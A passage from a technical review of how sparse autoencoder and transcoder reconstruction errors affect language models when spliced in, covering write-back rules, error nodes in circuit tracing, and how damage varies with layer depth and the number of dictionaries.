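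Gurnee thought the argument made sense but pointed out that, if it were right, nearly every reconstruction would do unusually high damage, whereas many did no more damage than random replacements. Another reader suggested that a dictionary omits some features entirely, while random noise slightly blurs all of them.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later found the kind of sensitivity that the first explanation requires. Their exponent p from the previous section is above 2 when single directions have a stronger effect than mixtures of them, and it was about 2.4 for directions that separate matched prompts. As a control, they averaged the differences between 30 pairs of unrelated activations to get directions that share the activations' covariance but don't correspond to any concept. For these directions, p was 2.05. When they gradually rotated the concept directions toward random ones, p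 fell steadily to 2. Covariance alone therefore cannot explain why single features have a stronger effect than mixtures.

A rough calculation shows how much this could contribute to Gurnee's gap. It assumes that the rule holds for 768 perpendicular directions of equal sensitivity, although Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested only two at a time. An error spread evenly over all 768 then has to be 768^(1/2 − 1/p) times as long as an error concentrated in one direction to have the same effect. At p = 2.3, this factor is about 1.5, the low end of Gurnee's range. The true p may be higher, since the directions in the experiment only approximate the network's own features. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4, and at p = 3 the factor is about 3.

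These figures are for an error along a single feature, but a real dictionary error is probably a mixture of many missed features. This would fit Lee and Heimersheim's result at layer 6, where noise with the right covariance did as much damage as dictionary errors even though it wasn't aligned with any particular feature.

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) propose a broader mechanism, in which a network's layers funnel disturbed activations back toward regions that produce coherent text. They observed separate basins along directions that change the text's meaning, and pushing an activation far enough moved it from one basin to the next. If they are right, most random errors leave an activation in its basin, while an error of the same size along a meaningful direction is more likely to push it out.

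It is also possible that reconstructions do extra damage because they are implausible combinations of entries, unlike anything the network normally produces. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, looked at how the network responds to such combinations. They moved a real activation at layer 1 toward various targets in steps of length 0.5 and recorded the step at which the final layer's activation changed fastest:

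| Target | Average step of fastest change |
|---|---|
| Another real activation | 41.1 |
| Synthetic: entries similar in frequency and in their angles to the strongest entry | 43.5 |
| Synthetic: entries similar in frequency only | 49.6 |
| Random point with matched mean and covariance | 52.5 |

The network responds to a combination of dictionary entries more as it would to a real activation if the angles between the entries are also realistic. Randomly selecting entries that are individually reasonable is not enough. Even with the better synthetic activations, it took less added noise than with real ones to change the network's final activations.

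Reconstructions also consist of dictionary entries, but Giglemiani and colleagues found that reconstruction error contributed very little to the difference between synthetic and real activations. A reconstruction may behave more normally than a synthetic activation because it keeps the combination of entries that the encoder found in a real one. The experiment covered only one early layer and the last token of ten-token prompts, so it is weak evidence about the middle layers, where researchers more often use dictionaries.

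### How much of the error is predictable

Random noise has no connection to the particular activation it disturbs, even if its covariance is realistic. Dictionary errors are closely tied to the activation. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, showed this for 329 dictionaries from the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope collections. For each dictionary, they fitted a matrix B on 150,000 activations to predict the error as

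e ≈ Bh

and tested it on another 97,000. The prediction explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, or about half as a round figure. A similar regression predicted the squared length of the error much more accurately, explaining between 70% and 95% of its variance and often more than 90%. Random errors would be unpredictable in both respects.

A missing dictionary entry is enough to produce a linear error. If a unit direction d is perpendicular to every dictionary entry, the reconstruction misses the component (d·h)d of each activation h, which is a linear function of h. Shrinkage would also produce a linear error, since a dictionary that always returned 0.9h would have an error of 0.1h. Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations. But if shrinkage were the only source of linear error, the predicted error Bh would have a cosine similarity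 of 1 with h, and Engels and colleagues measured about 0.5.

They call the remainder, e − Bh, the nonlinear error. Sparsity rules can produce it because they treat the same direction differently in different activations. For example, a JumpReLU entry drops a component only in those activations where it falls below the threshold. To measure the remainder on the same scale as ordinary FVU, Engels and colleagues add the linear prediction to the reconstruction and compute

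FVU_nonlinear = 1 − R²(h, ĥ + Bh)

where R² is the fraction of the variance of h that ĥ + Bh explains.

In the middle layers of both Gemma models, FVU_nonlinear stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, as long as the number of active entries did not change. The total error fell only because its linear part did. If that trend continues, adding entries will never remove the nonlinear error, although allowing more of them to be active does reduce it. The encoder does not seem to be the main obstacle to removing this error. When Engels and colleagues replaced it with a slower search for the best code, using the same decoder and number of active entries, total FVU fell by 3 to 5% but the nonlinear part stayed almost the same.

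They also trained a new dictionary on each part of the error from a Gemma 2 9B dictionary, chosen because its linear and nonlinear parts were about equal in size. The dictionary for the linear part left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the nonlinear part, and its entries scored about five percentage points higher on an automated test of interpretability. The linear part therefore seems to contain more features that the original dictionary had not learned. But both new dictionaries left most of the variance unexplained and the difference between them is modest, so neither part consists purely of missing features.

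Engels and colleagues tested which part of the error causes the splice cost in Gemma 2 9B. At layer 20, they replaced the activation with ĥ plus the linear error, then with ĥ plus the nonlinear error, and compared each loss with the loss for ĥ alone. Restoring either part removed a share of the splice cost roughly in proportion to its size, with perhaps slightly more than its share for the linear part. This is evidence against the idea that the nonlinear error causes most of the splice cost. The experiment compared the two parts only with each other, so it doesn't show whether the error as a whole is worse than random noise.

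*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) also supports the view that part of the linear error is ordinary content that the dictionary had no room for. It describes dictionaries trained only on clinical text for Gemma 2 9B. On that kind of text, their errors were smaller than those of Gemma Scope and harder to predict with a linear map, so a larger share of the error was nonlinear. Training on a narrower subject apparently leaves room for features that a general dictionary has to omit.

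Some content may be a poor fit for any sparse code. Gurnee's example was token position, which GPT-2 encodes in about 20 dimensions, so reconstructing position alone accurately would need about 20 active entries. *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not* describes a possible remedy, which is to add a small linear channel alongside the dictionary. The channel can carry up to 24 dimensions of the activation and has no sparsity constraint. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, it reduced the number of dictionary entries active on a large share of tokens by up to 84%.

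### What is left of the word "pathological"

Gurnee's measurement has held up on GPT-2 small, but calling the errors "pathological" implies that a dictionary trained on squared error makes unusually harmful ones, and the evidence for that is now weak. Much of the extra damage would be expected from any error that varies in the same directions as real activations. Lee and Heimersheim's results varied too much between layers to support the claim by Engels and colleagues that the effect disappeared with the better baseline.

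No published work appears to have repeated the full comparison on a larger model. The results on Gemma and Llama concern the structure of dictionary errors or the network's sensitivity to chosen directions, and none gives the ratio of damage from dictionary errors to damage from realistic noise. Gurnee's factors of 2.2 to 4.5 should therefore not be assumed to hold for current models.

The errors are systematic, and they can carry information that the network uses. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a preliminary study of Gemma 2 2B, examined sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate", in which the next verb has to agree with "girls". Copying the dictionary errors from a sentence with a singular subject into one with a plural subject, or the reverse, made the wrong verb form more likely, so the errors must have contained information about the subject's number. Removing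 the errors of residual-stream dictionaries also did much more damage than removing those of attention and MLP dictionaries. Gurnee saw a similar difference between residual-stream and attention dictionaries.

A model's output can change a lot without its predictions getting worse. *ScopeSAE* (2026) presents a dictionary that discards parts of the activation that do not help predict the next token. With 64 active entries, this dictionary had about 4.5 times the output KL of a TopK dictionary and almost twice the normalized error, yet the spliced model predicted the next token better than the original model did. In Gurnee's experiment, the loss rose with output KL, so those errors did make the predictions worse.

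## What happens to the reconstruction error at write-back

When a researcher edits a dictionary's code, replacement write-back discards the reconstruction error e, while residual write-back keeps it. Because the error can carry information the network uses, the same edit can have different effects under the two rules. The choice also matters in circuit analysis, where researchers trace a prediction through many dictionary entries and usually keep the error as an unexplained term.

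### Two rules that differ by the error

Let z be the code for the activation h, and let z′ be the code after an edit, such as setting one entry to zero. As before, D and c are the decoder's matrix and bias, so the reconstruction is ĥ = Dz + c. The later layers then receive one of the following:

replacement: Dz′ + c

residual: h + D(z′ − z)

Subtracting the replacement from the residual version gives

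h + D(z′ − z) − (Dz′ + c) = h − (Dz + c) = e

The two rules therefore differ by exactly e, whatever the edit.

Papers implement the residual rule in several equivalent ways. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) decodes the edited code and then adds e. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) subtracts from h each ablated entry's contribution, which is the entry's weight times its direction. Steering a model by adding a multiple of one decoder direction to h is also residual write-back, with z′ larger than z in a single entry.

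Without an edit, z′ equals z, so the residual rule returns h for any dictionary. Unedited residual write-back therefore cannot test a dictionary, because even an untrained one gives the spliced model a loss recovered of 1 and an output KL of 0.

It is also possible to keep only part of the error. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026), which concerns image generators, moves the activation some of the way toward its reconstruction:

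(1 − β)h + βĥ = ĥ + (1 − β)e

At β = 0 this is the original activation, and at β = 1 it is replacement without an edit.

The toy network from the first section shows how much the rule can matter. Its activation was h = (2, 1, 0.5), and its score for "yes" was h₁ + 4h₃ − 2. The TopK dictionary with k = 2 gave the code (2, 1, 0, 0) and the error (0, 0, 0.5).

| Edit | Edited code z′ | Replacement | Probability of "yes" | Residual | Probability of "yes" |
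|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1, 0, 0) | (2, 1, 0) | 50% | (2, 1, 0.5) | 88% |
| Second entry set to 0 | (2, 0, 0, 0) | (1.2, 1.6, 0) | 31% | (1.2, 1.6, 0.5) | 77% |
| Third entry set to 0.5 | (2, 1, 0.5, 0) | (2, 1, 0.5) | 88% | (2, 1, 1) | 98% |

Ablating the second entry under the residual rule lowers the probability by 11 percentage points. Under the replacement rule, the probability ends up 57 points below its original value, but 38 of those points come from discarding the error.

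The last row shows a disadvantage of the residual rule. The original activation already contains 0.5 of the third direction, all of it in the error. Setting the third entry to 0.5 restores the original activation under the replacement rule, but doubles the amount of that direction under the residual rule, which keeps the error. Researchers who clamp an entry while keeping the error therefore do not fully control how much of that direction the later layers receive.

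### Confounds in ablation and steering

Replacement write-back measures what the code leaves out, but the result of every edit then includes the effect of that omission. The usual remedy is to compare the edited reconstruction with the unedited reconstruction, not the original activation. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) does this for both ablation and steering.

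The remedy is incomplete because the measured effect of the ablation still depends on whether the error is kept. In the toy network, the ablation lowers the probability from 50% to 31%, a drop of 19 points, compared with 11 points when the error is kept. The score falls by 0.8 in both cases, but a given change in score shifts the probability more when it starts near 50% than when it starts near 0% or 100%. In a real network, the discrepancy could go in either direction and could be much larger, particularly if the reconstruction has already pushed the activation out of a stable region.

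Residual write-back avoids this problem because the edit is the only change. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) keeps the error in all its ablations, on four models from GPT-2 to Gemma 2 9B. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* studied entries that are active when a model learns a task from its prompt. Zeroing selected sets of these entries at the prompt's last token lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations of task and dictionary type, by 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points. The control ablations used random sets of the same size that were active about as often and as strongly. Since the error was always kept, poor reconstruction cannot explain the drops.

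Keeping the error also rules it out as a cause of poor results. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering language models, tested whether Gemma 2 models could follow an instruction while bringing in a given concept. Adding the decoder direction of a Gemma Scope entry scored 0.165 on average on a scale from 0 to 2, while asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894. This form of steering leaves the error unchanged, so the low score must have other causes. *AxBench* attributes it partly to the automatically generated labels used to match entries to concepts.

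A null result is harder to interpret under the residual rule. If ablating an entry changes nothing, the network may not be using that feature, or the error may contain a copy of it. Shrinkage alone can produce this copy. The toy dictionary trained with an L1 penalty gave the first direction a weight of 1.5 instead of 2, so ablating that entry leaves a quarter of that direction's weight in the activation. With the TopK dictionary, the third entry is already zero, so ablating it does nothing, even though the network's answer depends heavily on the third direction.

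*Many Are My Names* (2026) gives two more reasons why ablation can understate a feature's role, and both apply under either rule. Several dictionary entries may share one representation, so the others still carry it after one is ablated. The network may also recover the information from another token position.

To find out whether the error is responsible, a researcher has to change it too. One way is to run the ablation both with and without the error. If the behavior survives the ablation only when the error is kept, but also survives when the unedited reconstruction is used without the error, then the error was probably carrying a copy of the ablated information. Another way is to swap in the error from a contrasting prompt. The study of Gemma 2 2B described in the previous section did this with singular and plural subjects and found that the errors carried information about grammatical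 number.

No published work seems to compare the two rules directly on the same ablation or steering task. The nearest result is from robot control. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports that, with dictionaries that average over token positions, two models keep working only when write-back is residual. If the code was unedited, the algebra above guarantees that outcome.

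### Error nodes in sparse feature circuits

A circuit is a small part of a network that is supposed to account for a particular behavior. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built circuits from dictionary entries in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. They trained dictionaries for every layer's attention output, MLP output and residual stream. The reconstruction errors contained between 1% and 15% of the variance. Marks and colleagues kept them by treating the network as a graph in which each dictionary entry and each error vector is a node.

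Their main test was subject-verb agreement. The prompt "The teacher" calls for "is", while "The teachers" calls for "are". Let m be the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". The indirect effect of a node is the change in m when the node takes its value from the other prompt and the rest of the input stays the same:

indirect effect = m(node set to its value on "The teachers") − m(original)

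Running the model once for every node would be slow, so they estimated these effects from gradients and kept the nodes whose effect exceeded a threshold. They then set all other nodes to their average values and measured

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty))

where "empty" means that every node is at its average. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full model's average preference between the two verb forms.

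Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 nodes to account for half. This comparison is biased toward the dictionaries, because an error node is an entire vector and can hold far more information than a neuron. Marks and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement without error nodes. Removing the errors of the residual-stream dictionaries "severely disrupts" the model and limits how faithful any circuit can be. Removing the errors of the attention and MLP dictionaries does less damage.

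They also ran the opposite test, ablating the circuit and leaving the rest of the model alone. Ablating only a few nodes eliminated the model's performance on the task, even with every error still in place, so this model's errors could not sustain the behavior without the dictionary entries. This is compatible with the Gemma result, since an error can shift the probability of a verb form without being able to determine which form the model uses.

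Small circuits can leave out a lot. For sentences with a relative clause, such as "The athlete that the managers like", Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until the circuit was small enough to label by hand. It had 86 nodes, some of them reconstruction errors, and a faithfulness of 0.21.

### Error nodes in Anthropic's circuit tracing

Anthropic's method keeps the error in a similar way but uses transcoders instead of SAEs. A transcoder also has a sparse code, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input instead of rebuilding a single activation. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders. Each entry in the sparse code reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones.

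Ameisen and colleagues first replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer language model with the transcoder's predictions and discarded the errors. Their largest transcoder had 10 million entries and an average normalized error of about 11.5%. With it, the resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were harder than average, because they excluded those on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident.

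They then built a second version for each prompt they studied. It adds the missing error at every layer and token position as a constant, and it fixes the attention patterns and normalization scaling factors at their original values. Its output matches the original model's exactly. They drew an attribution graph from this version, in which the nodes are tokens, active transcoder entries, errors and possible outputs, and the edges are the direct effects of one node on another. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graph does not show what produces the errors.

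Two scores describe how much of the graph depends on errors. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines them as follows:

- The completeness score is the share of each node's incoming influence that comes from nodes other than errors, averaged over nodes and weighted by their influence on the output.
- The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens without passing through an error.

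For one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37. Error nodes therefore accounted for 39% of the influence on the output in the first graph and 63% in the second, although the completeness scores were nearly equal.

The replacement score falls faster because losses multiply along a path. If every node receives a share r of its input from non-error nodes, a fraction rⁿ of the influence remains after n steps. On another prompt, paths averaged 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 steps with the per-layer ones. With these lengths, rⁿ gives 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40, close to the reported replacement scores. This is only a rough check because the lengths and scores come from different prompts, but it suggests that much of the difference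 between the two graphs comes from path length.

*Cross-Layer TopK* found a similar difference in sensitivity between the scores. Its method lets a transcoder distribute active entries freely across layers instead of fixing the number per layer. With 360 active entries per token in both cases, this raised the replacement score by 0.04 and the completeness score by only 0.008, averaged over 100 prompts.

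### Whether keeping the error hides the dictionary's failure

The argument for keeping the error is that a good experiment changes one thing at a time. Discarding the error while testing whether the network uses a particular direction also removes everything the dictionary failed to capture. If the model can't do the task without the error, an ablation that discards it is weak evidence about how the intact model works.

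In an experiment by Marks and colleagues, leaving the errors in place caused no trouble. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. They then inspected the 67 dictionary entries in the classifier's circuit and ablated the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession, without changing the errors. On a balanced set of biographies, the classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to the 50% expected by chance, while its accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%. They also retrained the classifier on the original biographies, which could have taught it to use any gender information left in the errors, but its accuracy on gender fell further, to 52.0%.

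Researchers who keep the error can also measure its effect. Marks and colleagues noticed that with better dictionaries, error nodes accounted for a smaller share of the total effect, and suggested using this share to measure a dictionary's quality.

The objection is that agreement with the original model means nothing if the method adds back whatever is missing. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that Anthropic's graphs reproduce the model exactly only because the error nodes contain everything the transcoders fail to capture. In the worst case, the graph consists almost entirely of error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues describe a model refusing a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not trace what had triggered the refusal. Even in ordinary circuits, the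 error node is often among the most important contributors, according to *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025).

*Circuit-Diff* (2026) changed a fact stored in a model's weights but kept a transcoder trained on the unedited model. On prompts about the changed fact, the replacement score fell by about 0.3 and the completeness score by only about 0.06. Neither score moved much on related prompts that the edit was not meant to affect. *Circuit-Diff* concludes that the error nodes were absorbing what the transcoder could no longer represent. Part of the difference between the two drops is expected, because the replacement score multiplies losses along a path, but a user who looked only at the completeness score would have missed most of the transcoder's failure.

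The graph and the model can also respond differently to a change even when they agree exactly on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes in the original model and in the version with constant errors. One layer later, the effects in the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4, and the discrepancies grew over later layers. Larger transcoders, which have smaller reconstruction errors, matched the direction of the effects slightly less well. To change the model's prediction, Ameisen and colleagues often had to set entries to negative multiples of their original values instead of to zero. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of the underlying mechanisms, and copies left in the error could be one reason.

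The two arguments concern different claims. Residual write-back is the better control for testing whether a particular edit changes the model's output. Testing whether a dictionary accounts for a behavior requires leaving the error out, because adding the error back preserves the behavior even if the dictionary is useless.

Another way to avoid reconstruction error is to build circuits from components that don't produce it, such as individual MLP neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, repeating the agreement test on Llama 3.1 8B. They used the activations inside the MLP instead of its output, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller than earlier neuron circuits, and they estimated each neuron's effect with a better method. With both changes, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness. The neuron circuits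 were then about as small as SAE circuits, even though the SAE circuits could include error nodes.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports less favorable results for neurons. An MLP that keeps all its neurons has a replacement score of 1 because there is no reconstruction error. With only 10 to 100 active per token, neurons scored lower than the Gemma Scope transcoders, but not lower than TopK transcoders. Neuron circuits also don't explain the attention layers, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

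## Where the dictionary is inserted, and how many are used

Two dictionaries with the same FVU can reduce a model's performance by very different amounts if they are spliced in at different places in the network. The layers after a splice can enlarge or shrink the error, and a dictionary on the residual stream replaces much more of the network's computation than one on a single layer's output. When a researcher splices in several dictionaries, the later ones encode activations that the earlier ones have distorted.

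### How later layers change an error

Write f(h) for everything that one layer adds to the residual stream, so that h_new = h + f(h). If an earlier splice has changed h by a small error e, the error after this layer is

e_new ≈ e + Ae

where A is the table of derivatives of f. The first term is the old error, which the residual stream carries forward unchanged. The second is the layer's response to it. If Ae points roughly the same way as e, the error grows, and if it points the opposite way, the error shrinks.

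These changes multiply from layer to layer. Meta's language model Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, numbered from 0, so 27 layers follow a splice at layer 4 and only one follows a splice at layer 30. If every layer lengthened an error by 5%, the error from layer 4 would be 1.05²⁷ ≈ 3.7 times as long when it reached the output. Output KL grows with the square of the error's length, so it would be 14 times as large as without amplification, compared with 1.1 times for the splice at layer 30. If every layer shortened the error by 5% instead, the output KL from layer 4 would fall to 6% of its unamplified value.

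Normalization is one source of damping. Each layer rescales its input to a standard length, which limits the effect of an error that makes the activation longer. The error-corrected model that Ameisen and colleagues built may lack this damping because it keeps the normalization factors fixed. The effects of small changes in that model drifted only gradually in direction from those in the original model, but their size could become very inaccurate after several layers. The researchers suspect that the fixed normalization caused the errors in size.

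### The evidence on depth

The damage from inserting a dictionary therefore depends on both the error at that layer and how later layers change that error. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, tried to separate these two factors in Llama-3-8B. They inserted public residual-stream dictionaries at eight layers, one layer at a time, kept the 64 largest entries of each code, and ran the model on 32-token passages of web text.

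| Layer | Output KL (bits) | Same most likely token | Loss (bits) | HellaSwag accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.05 | 0.8% | 15.72 | 27.3% |
| 8 | 11.14 | 0.0% | 15.15 | 25.2% |
| 12 | 7.70 | 14.7% | 12.13 | 30.6% |
| 16 | 5.93 | 18.1% | 10.72 | 40.3% |
| 20 | 3.87 | 36.2% | 8.73 | 44.1% |
| 24 | 2.96 | 46.6% | 7.90 | 54.1% |
| 28 | 3.06 | 49.6% | 7.84 | 56.2% |
| 30 | 1.11 | 67.0% | 6.21 | 58.2% |
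| No splice | 0 | 100% | 5.29 | 63.4% |

The losses use smoothed probabilities, an equal mix of the model's probabilities and a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. The uniform distribution alone would score 16.97 bits. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible of four endings, so chance is 25%. The HellaSwag column comes from a version of the splice limited to dictionary entries that were active on a separate sample of text. This limit hardly changes the loss.

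Inserting a dictionary at layer 4 or 8 preserves almost none of the model's behavior. To find out whether the early dictionaries are worse or just farther from the output, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal ran the original activation and its reconstruction through the next n layers, then measured the KL divergence between the distributions they read from the two results. When n is 0 or 1, the divergence mostly reflects the local error, and its growth with n reflects how much the later layers amplify that error.

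At layers 4 and 8, the local error was already noticeable and grew sharply within one or two layers, and the divergence eventually exceeded 11 bits. At layers 12, 16 and 20, it started lower but kept growing. At layers 24, 28 and 30, it started low and stayed nearly flat. The divergences differed across depths even at n = 0 and 1, so distance from the output can't be the only difference. The later dictionaries seem to have both smaller errors and weaker amplification.

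The damage in this experiment is unusually large, however. The middle-layer dictionary that Delisle and Tan trained for Llama 3.1 8B, also with 64 active entries, raised the loss by 0.089 nats, the natural-logarithm unit used for losses elsewhere. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's rise at layer 16 is 5.4 bits, or 3.8 nats, more than forty times as much. Depth cannot explain the gap, because both are middle layers of nearly identical models. A likely cause is that the public dictionaries were trained with 192 active entries, whereas Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept only 64 to match sparsity across all the models in their study. The ranking of layers may therefore partly reflect which dictionaries are most degraded by losing two thirds of their active entries.

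Insertion depth made little difference in GPT-2 small. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal spliced dictionaries into layers 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 and computed a certificate for each, an upper bound on the original model's loss calculated partly from the spliced model. The certificate was similar at all six layers. Splicing at layer 6 raised the loss only from 7.19 to 7.39 bits. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, which leaves less room for amplification, but its dictionaries came from a different training recipe, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model.

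Qwen3-1.7B fits neither pattern. He and colleagues found that residual-stream and MLP dictionaries preserved most of its performance at layers 0 and 1, much less at layers 2 to 4, and gradually more from layer 5 onward. Errors at the first two layers pass through the most later layers, so distance from the output cannot be the main factor there. They suggest that the first layers hold simple local features that are easy to encode. Reconstruction quality can also dip in the middle of a network. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that reconstructions in a 12-layer image classifier explained at least 96% of the variance at the first and last layers but only about 86% around layers 7 to 9.

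Some of the best evidence for amplification comes from repairing the model instead of the dictionary. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) froze a dictionary and trained small corrections to the network's weights so that the spliced model's output would match the original's. In Gemma 2 2B, correcting only the layer right after the splice gave 88% of the improvement from correcting all later layers. Correcting a single layer farther away helped less, which suggests that an error is easiest to contain before many layers have processed it.

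### Residual stream, MLP output and attention output

After layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the residual stream activation is the sum of 27 terms: the token's initial vector, 13 attention outputs and 13 MLP outputs. If the terms are uncorrelated and each has variance s, a dictionary with an FVU of 0.1 has an average squared error of 0.1s on one MLP output, but 2.7s on the residual stream. If the network is also equally sensitive to both errors, the output KL under the quadratic approximation is 27 times as large for the residual-stream splice.

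The factor of 27 is only an illustration, because real updates differ in size and partly overlap. The difference arises because a residual-stream splice replaces the sum of all 27 terms at that position, whereas a splice at one MLP output replaces one term and lets the other 26 reach the later layers unchanged.

Lieberum and colleagues observed this difference in the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. FVU was roughly comparable at the three sites, but splicing in the reconstruction did consistently more damage at the residual stream. They offer the same explanation and note that replacing the residual stream with its average also does far more damage than replacing a single layer's output with its average. Gurnee, working on GPT-2, and Marks and colleagues, working on Pythia, also found residual-stream errors the most harmful.

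The Qwen3 results partly disagree. He et al. report that residual-stream and MLP dictionaries both recover the model's performance better than attention dictionaries. Their measure may explain the difference. They call it delta LM loss, which usually means the increase in loss from splicing in a dictionary, but they describe it as how much performance is recovered. If the score is rescaled like loss recovered, it favors the residual stream, because deleting the residual stream raises the loss so much. For example, if a residual-stream splice raises the loss by 0.2 and deletion raises it by 8, loss recovered is 0.975. If an attention splice raises the loss by only 0.03 but deletion raises it by 0.1, loss recovered is 0.70.

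This problem affects the comparison between MLP and attention less, since each is a single update to the stream. In Qwen3-4B, MLP dictionaries recovered performance better than attention dictionaries, even though those for the middle MLP layers explained notably less variance than those for attention outputs. He and colleagues think that errors in attention outputs do more harm because these outputs depend more closely on relationships between tokens, but they did not test this explanation. Some of the attention dictionaries may also be poor. In Qwen3-1.7B, those with 65,000 entries gave less stable results than those with 16,000 at the same sparsity, and the larger one at layer 2 explained unusually little variance.

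### Several dictionaries at once

Circuit analysis often needs dictionaries at many layers. Suppose n of them each cause an output KL of κ when used alone, and each changes the logits by a small amount. If the changes simply add, squaring their sum gives the n separate effects plus a cross term for every pair. With an average correlation of ρ between the changes, the total is

output KL ≈ nκ[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

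For five dictionaries with an output KL of 0.1 each:

| Correlation between the changes | Total output KL |
|---|---|
| −0.2 (they partly cancel) | 0.1 |
| 0 (unrelated) | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 (identical) | 2.5 |

Amplification between the splices can raise the total further. Suppose each dictionary adds an error of length 1 in the same direction, and the layers between one dictionary and the next lengthen the accumulated error by 20%. After five dictionaries its length is

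1 + 1.2 + 1.2² + 1.2³ + 1.2⁴ ≈ 7.4

If the last dictionary alone would cause an output KL of 0.1, the quadratic rule gives a total of 0.1 × 7.4² ≈ 5.5, but the rule is unreliable for errors that large.

These sums assume that each dictionary makes the same error as it would alone. A later dictionary may make a smaller error if it and an earlier one, both in the residual stream, omit the same direction, because the earlier one has already removed it, unless a layer in between writes it again. A later dictionary may also make a larger error, because it was fitted to the original model's activations and now receives distorted ones.

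Chen and colleagues measured the combined effect in Llama 3.1 8B with dictionaries from the Llama Scope collection, each with 50 active entries:

| Layers with a dictionary | Loss (nats) | Loss after correcting the model |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30 | 3.55 | 2.45 |
| 6, 12, 18, 24, 30 | almost 10 | not stated |
| 4, 8, 12, 16, 20, 24, 28 | 7.83 | 2.78 |

With five dictionaries inserted, the model predicted text worse than a model that uses only token frequencies. Seven dictionaries did less damage than five, so the number of dictionaries alone does not determine the loss. The two sets use different layers, and nobody has tested which layer or combination of layers is responsible.

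The last column comes from the same kind of weight correction as before, trained on 15 million tokens with all the dictionaries in place. The large improvement suggests that much of the damage occurs because later layers respond badly to unfamiliar inputs, even though the reconstructions still contain enough information to predict the text. But the corrections here covered every layer, including those before a dictionary, so the improvement could also come from activations becoming easier to encode. The correction also changes the model, so the low loss is weaker evidence that the dictionaries capture the original model's computation.

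### Replacing every MLP

The usual reference point for a full replacement model, in which transcoders replace every MLP, is still the 50% agreement that Ameisen and colleagues found. Barez and colleagues repeat it in their November 2026 survey. In this test, attention ran normally and the transcoder replaced 17 MLPs, because the first of the model's 18 layers has no MLP.

If each of the 17 replacements independently had a 96% chance of leaving the most likely token unchanged, the chance that all 17 would leave it unchanged would be 0.96¹⁷, or about 50%. But the errors are not independent, because the transcoder was trained only on the original model's activations, and in the replacement model it receives activations that its own errors have changed.

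Agreement improved with the size of the cross-layer transcoder and was higher than with a separate transcoder for each layer. One likely reason is that part of a late layer's output comes from entries computed at earlier layers, before many errors have accumulated.

This advantage can come with a less accurate account of the computation. On a prompt about Copenhagen, Ameisen and colleagues' per-layer transcoders showed a chain of seven Copenhagen entries activating one another, while the cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to entries in layer 1. *Cross-layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits* (Lange et al., 2026) describes a toy network built with a known multi-step circuit. A cross-layer transcoder could rewrite that circuit as a sum of one-step circuits with the same output, and the usual sparsity penalties favor such rewrites. A high agreement rate therefore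 doesn't guarantee a correct description of how the model reached its answer.

FVU is also a poor guide to the behavior of a full replacement model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* kept only the most active neurons in each MLP of Gemma 3 4B and passed the result through a trained linear map. This gave a substantially higher FVU than transcoders but a lower output KL, and the same happened in other models. Adding more terms to the map reduced FVU without improving output KL. However, the map was trained partly on the whole model's output KL, so the layers could learn to compensate for one another's errors. The public transcoders were not trained this way, which may explain part of the difference in output KL.

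### Text and images that the spliced model produces itself

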